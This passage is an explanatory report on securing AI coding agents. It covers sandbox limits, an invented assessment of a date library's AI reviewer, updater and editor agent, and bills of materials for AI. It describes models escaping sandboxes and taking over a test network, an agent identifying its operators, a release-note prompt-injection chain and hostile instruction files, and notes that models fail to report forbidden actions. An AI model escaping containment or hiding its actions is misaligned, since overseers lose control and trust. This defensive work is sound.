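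In the 0DIN attack, a project's setup script opened a shell for the attackers. In this setup, the script would run inside the container, where the attackers would find the project's source code but no SSH keys or cloud credentials. The firewall should refuse the connection to their server unless the developer had permitted it. Any backdoor they added would stay in the local copy until the developer forwarded it. The simulated attacks by Astra would also have been harder, because the firewall could block GitHub, which the agent wouldn't need.

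Terok does not block every attack. The vault hides a key's value, but a hijacked agent can still use the key through the proxy, for example to run up the bill for the model. It can also send stolen source code to a permitted site. The repository safeguard depends entirely on the developer's review. Vyskočil and colleagues concede that this review is difficult, especially if the agent hides its actions, though the developer can check a finished result instead of every step. After the developer forwards a change, the project's ordinary pipeline runs the change with its own credentials, outside Terok's protection.

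The paper describes the design and the software but does not measure how much Terok slows the agents down, how many tasks they still complete or how many attacks it stops. A team that adopts it would have to measure these itself. Developers would immediately have some extra work, such as permitting new sites and forwarding changes by hand. Terok also can't yet pass issues and pull requests between the agent and the real repository, so it is less suited to an agent that triages a public project than to one that writes code for a developer.

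### When the sandbox fails

Terok's threat model treats the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, as trusted and does not cover escapes from the container. By default, the container shares that kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let a program escape. Terok can instead run the task in a micro-VM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, but the researchers still describe this option as experimental.

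Trusting the kernel was easier to justify before models could find such flaws. OpenAI reports that Astra, in supervised tests, escaped from a browser's sandbox and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. Gooding adds that the attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. Astra had the source code and up to 64 helper agents, and the human experts were not allowed to give it ideas. Irregular, an outside laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its tests. A container is still a strong barrier against an agent that has misread a task, but a team that gives untrusted work to one of the most capable models should prefer a separate virtual machine.

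Configuration mistakes can also undermine access limits without any new exploit. One such mistake gave Claude internet access in Anthropic's tests, and another weakened a network that AISI had built to be hard to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over this network in every completed run, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively. A misconfigured router had let the agents imitate connections from inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI intended.

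A sandbox can leak information to the component inside it, even if the component doesn't escape. AISI placed the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was, and reconstructed part of its research history. An attacker could use such details to make a forged message more convincing.

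The network the Astra models took over had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI systems responding to alarms. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautions against concluding that a model could evade a capable security team. His advice, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, includes removing internet access from systems that don't need it, watching for suspicious activity and being able to isolate a compromised machine. A coding agent's firewall log should be stored where the agent can't change it, and someone should receive an alert when the agent repeatedly tries to reach blocked servers.

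The team should also consider what an agent could reach if it escaped its sandbox. On a developer's own laptop, it could find the keys the sandbox was meant to protect. It would gain much less on a separate machine that holds no production credentials and cannot reach the company's internal network.

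## Carrying out an assessment

An assessment should end with a decision about what each AI component may do on a particular project. The date library can serve as an example. The project, its settings and its test results are invented, but its weaknesses resemble those of real projects.

Four volunteers maintain the library on GitHub and publish it on npm. They use three AI components. An AI reviewer in the CI/CD pipeline comments on every pull request and can approve it. An updater checks the library's dependencies for new releases every night, reads the release notes, adapts the library's code if necessary and opens a pull request. Three of the maintainers have an editor agent on their laptops, with an MCP server that fetches issues from GitHub.

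Before testing anything, the assessor asks the maintainers which outcomes they most want to prevent. They name malicious code in a release, theft of a credential and takeover of a laptop. They don't mention clumsy review comments, so the assessor won't spend time on them. Thoughtworks recommends that the team building the software take primary responsibility for its AI tools, with guidance from security specialists. This project has no specialists, so the maintainers will have to keep the assessment up to date themselves.

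### What a bill of materials lists

The assessor first needs an inventory. The library already has a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on each other. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in other countries. It sets out 17 data fields. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, dependency relationships, hash, and the algorithm that produced the hash. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, when and with which program.

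An SBOM is most useful when somebody reports a vulnerability, because a team can use it to check whether its software contains the affected component. The date library's SBOM lists 14 packages. The maintainers chose three of them, and the other 11 are indirect dependencies.

None of the AI components appears in the SBOM, because an SBOM lists what is in the software, while the reviewer, the updater and the editor agent only act on the software. If an attacker used the reviewer to get a backdoor into the library's own code, the SBOM's list of packages would still be correct.

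The assessor therefore makes a second inventory, which treats each AI component as a system with its own parts. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an SBOM for AI, which supplement those for an ordinary SBOM. They cover the system as a whole, its models and datasets, the infrastructure it runs on, its security measures and its performance. The elements for each model include how its producer trained it, its known limitations and a hash of the model file.

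The two most widely used SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have extensions for AI. SPDX's *AI* profile describes AI systems and models, and an example record gives a model's training settings, accuracy score and energy use. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* also covers a model's architecture, datasets and prompt templates. It identifies an open-weights model by the commit hash of its repository, so two versions with the same name have different identifiers. Each quantized file can have its own entry.

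For a project that uses hosted models, these records leave out much of what an assessor needs:

| Part of an AI component | Where a bill of materials has room for it | What the maintainers can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model's version | A standard field | The provider's label, which may stay the same when the weights change |
| Weights | A hash field | "Unknown", because only the provider has the file |
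| System prompt | No dedicated field for a hash of the prompt the agent loads | A hash, if the harness reveals the prompt |
| Instruction file | An ordinary file entry, which is optional | The hash of the version on the main branch |
| MCP server | An entry for the package or service | Its version, but not how its tools influence the agent |
| Freedom to act alone | An optional field in SPDX | Whether it acts without a person, but not what it can reach |

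CISA lets SBOM authors leave out non-code files but allows them to include security-relevant ones, such as configuration files. An SBOM can therefore meet this standard without listing an instruction file that controls what a reviewer looks for. The G7 elements don't mention system prompts or instruction files either. The CycloneDX guide covers prompt templates, so a careful author could record the review prompt there. But Chu found no CycloneDX equivalent for a hash of the system prompt taken when the agent loads it, and proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that requires this hash.

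For MCP servers, *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs to see the package and also the tool descriptions and parameters, because these directly affect what the agent plans and which tools it calls. The assessor saves the descriptions from the project's server and hashes them.

The Linux Foundation's SPDX guide lists autonomy as an optional field. The G7 group considered a similar element but left it out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy differently. Such an element could help people judge how much damage a compromise might do.

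Even a complete record may be wrong. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes a generator that fills in records from a model's Hugging Face page. The study checked that each record was readable and had the expected fields, so a false statement about the training data would pass. Many suppliers won't have a record to offer. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that adoption is still limited, partly because maintaining the records by hand takes so much work.

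When a field is empty, the assessor should follow CISA's rule and state whether the information is unknown or deliberately withheld. If the provider refuses to disclose a system prompt, the maintainers can ask again or choose another provider. If nobody knows which version of a tool is running, the maintainers can find out themselves.

Kapner and colleagues distinguish between what a configuration file declares, what the declaration means according to the documentation, and what happens in use. The inventory needs to record all three. The date library's configuration starts the MCP server without specifying a version, and npm's package runner may reuse a copy already on the machine. When the assessor checks the laptops, two are running version 1.4 of the server and the third 1.6.

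### Who can write to each input

The assessor next lists what each component reads and who could have written it. Anyone with a GitHub account can write the code, description and comments that the reviewer reads. They can also write the reviewer's AGENTS.md, because the workflow loads that file from the proposed version of the project.

The updater reads release notes for the 14 packages, and 31 people have publishing rights to those packages. Any of them, or anyone who steals one of their accounts, could put a hostile instruction for the updater in the notes. The editor agent reads public issues through the MCP server, so strangers can also get text into an agent that runs on a maintainer's laptop.

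The maintainers had overlooked that the updater can edit the project's workflow files, including the one that defines the reviewer's permissions. Its token allows this because the updater also keeps the project's GitHub Actions up to date.

### Following the permissions

Thoughtworks suggests asking whether each tool could change a local copy of the code, push to a repository, alter the pipeline or reach customer data. The assessor answers these questions by checking the permissions GitHub actually grants, then traces what happens to the component's output.

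Before a merge, the project requires passing tests and one approval, and the reviewer's approval counts. The updater merges its own pull requests once they meet these conditions. The release workflow then publishes each merged update automatically, so that users get security fixes quickly. The maintainers made these choices at different times and for sensible reasons, but together they allow an attack that no person would have a chance to stop:

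1. Someone who controls a dependency publishes a new version with hostile release notes.
2. The updater follows the notes and adds the attacker's code to its pull request.
3. The reviewer reads the updater's plausible description and approves the change.
4. The tests pass, the updater merges the change, and the release workflow publishes it to npm.

### Removing a permission instead of testing it

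One maintainer suggests testing the reviewer with hostile updates and keeping the arrangement if the reviewer catches them all. The assessor advises against this because a differently worded attack could still succeed, even if the reviewer had passed hundreds of tests.

The arrangement also saves very little work. The updater opens about 22 pull requests a month, and a maintainer needs about five minutes to check each one. Approving them by hand would take less than two hours a month.

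The maintainers remove the permission without testing the reviewer's resistance, because no realistic test result would justify the risk. From now on, only a maintainer's approval counts towards a merge. To check the new rule, the assessor spends a few minutes approving a test pull request with the reviewer's token and trying to merge it with the updater's token. GitHub blocks the merge.

### Choosing tests that could change a decision

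A test is worth running if at least one possible result would change what the maintainers allow. They want to know whether they can skip their own security check when the reviewer finds nothing. The assessor collects 20 old security bugs from this library and similar ones, then creates pull requests that reintroduce them in a private copy of the project.

With neutral descriptions, the reviewer flags 15 of the 20 flawed pull requests. It flags 7 when the descriptions contain persuasive arguments that the code is safe, and 4 when the pull requests include a hostile AGENTS.md file. It also reports the same problems in 6 of the 20 corrected versions.

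The problem with the instruction file is easy to fix. The maintainers change the workflow to load AGENTS.md from the main branch, and the reviewer then flags 14 of the bugs, even with the hostile file still in the pull requests. They could also hide the descriptions from the reviewer, but they want it to check whether a change does what its author claims. They decide to treat the reviewer's comments as hints and to keep checking security-sensitive code themselves.

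To check the editor agent, the assessor runs a script on each laptop, under the same account as the agent, to search for credentials. One laptop still has a valid npm publishing token from before the project switched to trusted publishing. The maintainers revoke it and set npm to refuse such tokens in future. They also move the agent into a container without access to their other files.

The assessor does not try to identify the hosted model. The project connects directly to the provider, so it has no independent source of genuine replies for comparison. Another test would also cost money without changing any permission.

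### The results

| Component | Question asked | Evidence obtained | What it rules out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's harness | Is it the code the vendor released? | The workflow pins a full commit hash that matches the vendor's release | A later change to the code behind the pin | Flaws in the release itself |
| Reviewer's model | Does a clean review show that a change is safe? | It flagged 15 of 20 known bugs, but only 7 with persuasive descriptions | Using a clean review in place of a person's check | Which weights produce the replies, and whether they contain a backdoor |
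| Reviewer's instruction file | Can an outsider replace it? | After the repair, a hostile AGENTS.md made almost no difference | Replacement of AGENTS.md through a pull request, with this version of the harness | Whether the harness loads other files from a pull request |
| Updater | Can it get code into a release without a person? | A script with its token could not merge a change that only the reviewer had approved | Merging on the reviewer's approval while the branch rule stands | Whether a maintainer would notice a hostile change in an update |
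| Editor agent | Which credentials can it reach? | The script found one publishing token, since revoked, and none in the new container | Theft of a credential from the places searched | Whether a program could escape from the container |
| MCP server | Do all the laptops run the same server? | After pinning, the version and tool descriptions match on all three | An unnoticed change to either, as long as somebody compares the hashes | Whether an issue it fetches could hijack the agent |
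| Release workflow | Can an agent's job pass files to it outside the merged code? | It uses a clean machine, no shared cache and the hashes in the lockfile | Tampering through the build cache | Malicious code that a maintainer has approved |

The reviewer may continue to read outsiders' pull requests and comment on them. Its token allows nothing else, and its account at the provider has a monthly spending limit. The updater may open pull requests but may no longer edit workflow files. It must also wait seven days before proposing a new release, unless the release fixes a vulnerability listed in a public database. The editor agent may run commands freely inside its container.

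The maintainers store the table with the raw prompts, replies and logs, the version of every tool, and the date of each test. They can also sign this record, but a signature would not show that its contents are accurate. CISA likewise treats the accuracy and completeness of an SBOM as separate from its signature.

### When the assessment goes out of date

Most changes affect only part of the assessment, so the maintainers note in advance what they would have to repeat:

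| Change | How the maintainers would notice | What they repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a harness | Somebody changes the pin | The permission checks and the instruction-file test |
| Edit to AGENTS.md or the review prompt | The file's history | The 20 known bugs |
| New tool, token or MCP server | A comparison with the inventory | The list of inputs and the permission trace |
| New tool descriptions | A different hash | A person's reading of the descriptions |
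| Announced model update | The provider's notice | The 20 known bugs |
| Silent model update | Possibly from regular tests | The 20 known bugs, several times |
| New attack on one of the tools | A security advisory or news report | The checks that the attack affects |

A new version of a harness can change what an unedited settings file does. Kapner and colleagues give the example of Claude Code, which since version 2.1.257 has ignored a project-level setting for bypassing permission prompts. That change made the tool stricter, but a later update could make it less strict.

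Silent model updates are the hardest changes to notice. CISA expects a new SBOM with each software release, but a provider can replace a hosted model between releases. The G7 elements include the date of the system's last update, which can be a model update, but a customer can't record a date that the provider never announced. If the provider offers dated model versions, the maintainers should choose one, although they still have to trust the provider not to change it.

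The maintainers also run the 20 known bugs through the reviewer every week. One week, it misses seven bugs it had caught before and catches one it had missed, so its total falls from 15 to 9. Suppose the model hasn't changed and each of these eight differences was equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as seven to one is then

2 × (1 + 8) / 2⁸ = 18 / 256 ≈ 7%

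A project that tests every week could get a result like this by chance several times a year. The maintainers therefore repeat the test twice, and the reviewer catches 8 of the bugs the first time and 10 the second. They conclude that the reviewer's behaviour has changed, but they can't tell whether the provider replaced the weights, edited a system prompt or adjusted a setting. An update that only made the reviewer easier to attack might not affect the results of this test.

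Because the reviewer can no longer approve merges, only the results for its model and instruction file are out of date after the update. The other rows depend on accounts, files and settings that the update did not change. Some changes will still go unnoticed, so the maintainers also schedule a full reassessment for six months later.

### What guidance and law require

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF) recommends practices for organisations that produce software. NIST published a draft of *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) in December 2025, but in May 2026 its website still listed version 1.1, from February 2022, as the final version. The framework is not a law, but a customer can require it in a contract.

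The SSDF recommends that producers secure their development tools, keep records of how those tools support secure development, and test the software they produce. The maintainers could meet the recommendations on tools mostly with documents and settings. Tests of the date library would show whether it reads dates safely, but not how the reviewer responds to a hostile instruction file.

NIST finalized the framework's AI profile, SP 800-218A, in July 2024. It describes the profile's additions as specific to AI model development. The volunteers don't develop a model, so they can use the profile mainly to find questions for the provider. The provider will probably answer with documents, which the volunteers can't check against the model.

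The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published by the security community OWASP in December 2025, is a voluntary list of risks such as hijacked goals and abused privileges. It has no pass mark, but comparing it with the results table reveals a gap in the assessment. The list includes poisoning of an agent's memory, and nobody had asked whether text from a hostile issue could end up in the notes that the editor agent saves between sessions. The maintainers don't need these notes, so they turn the feature off.

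The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) also publishes voluntary guidance. Its security baseline for open-source projects, first released in February 2025, includes restrictions on pipeline permissions, which an assessor can verify by trying to exceed them. Its 2025 guide to instructions for AI code assistants suggests text for files such as AGENTS.md. This text may lead to safer code, but its presence in the file does not show that the model follows it.

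The CISA and G7 elements are voluntary too. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the G7 guidance with parallel obligations in the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding law. As adopted in October 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and to meet most of its other obligations from 11 December 2027. CISA notes that manufacturers must include an SBOM in their technical documentation. A company that sells a product containing the date library is a manufacturer under the Act and must exercise due diligence over the components it uses, but volunteers who give a library away outside any commercial activity are not manufacturers.

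Besides documentation, the Act requires manufacturers to test the security of their products regularly. But these tests and the SBOM cover the product, which doesn't include an AI reviewer. A company could have its SBOM and test reports in order while its reviewer could still approve an attacker's change. If the tests missed the attacker's code, neither document would reveal the problem.

Bills of materials may soon include evidence of how agents behave. CycloneDX 2.0, announced for autumn 2026, has one record for what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where a person has to approve, and another for what the system actually does. The maintainers could then publish much of their assessment in a standard format. CycloneDX suggests that the agent could write the record of actual behaviour itself, for others to verify. Logs from the harness and GitHub would be a better source, because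 AISI found that models don't reliably report their forbidden actions.
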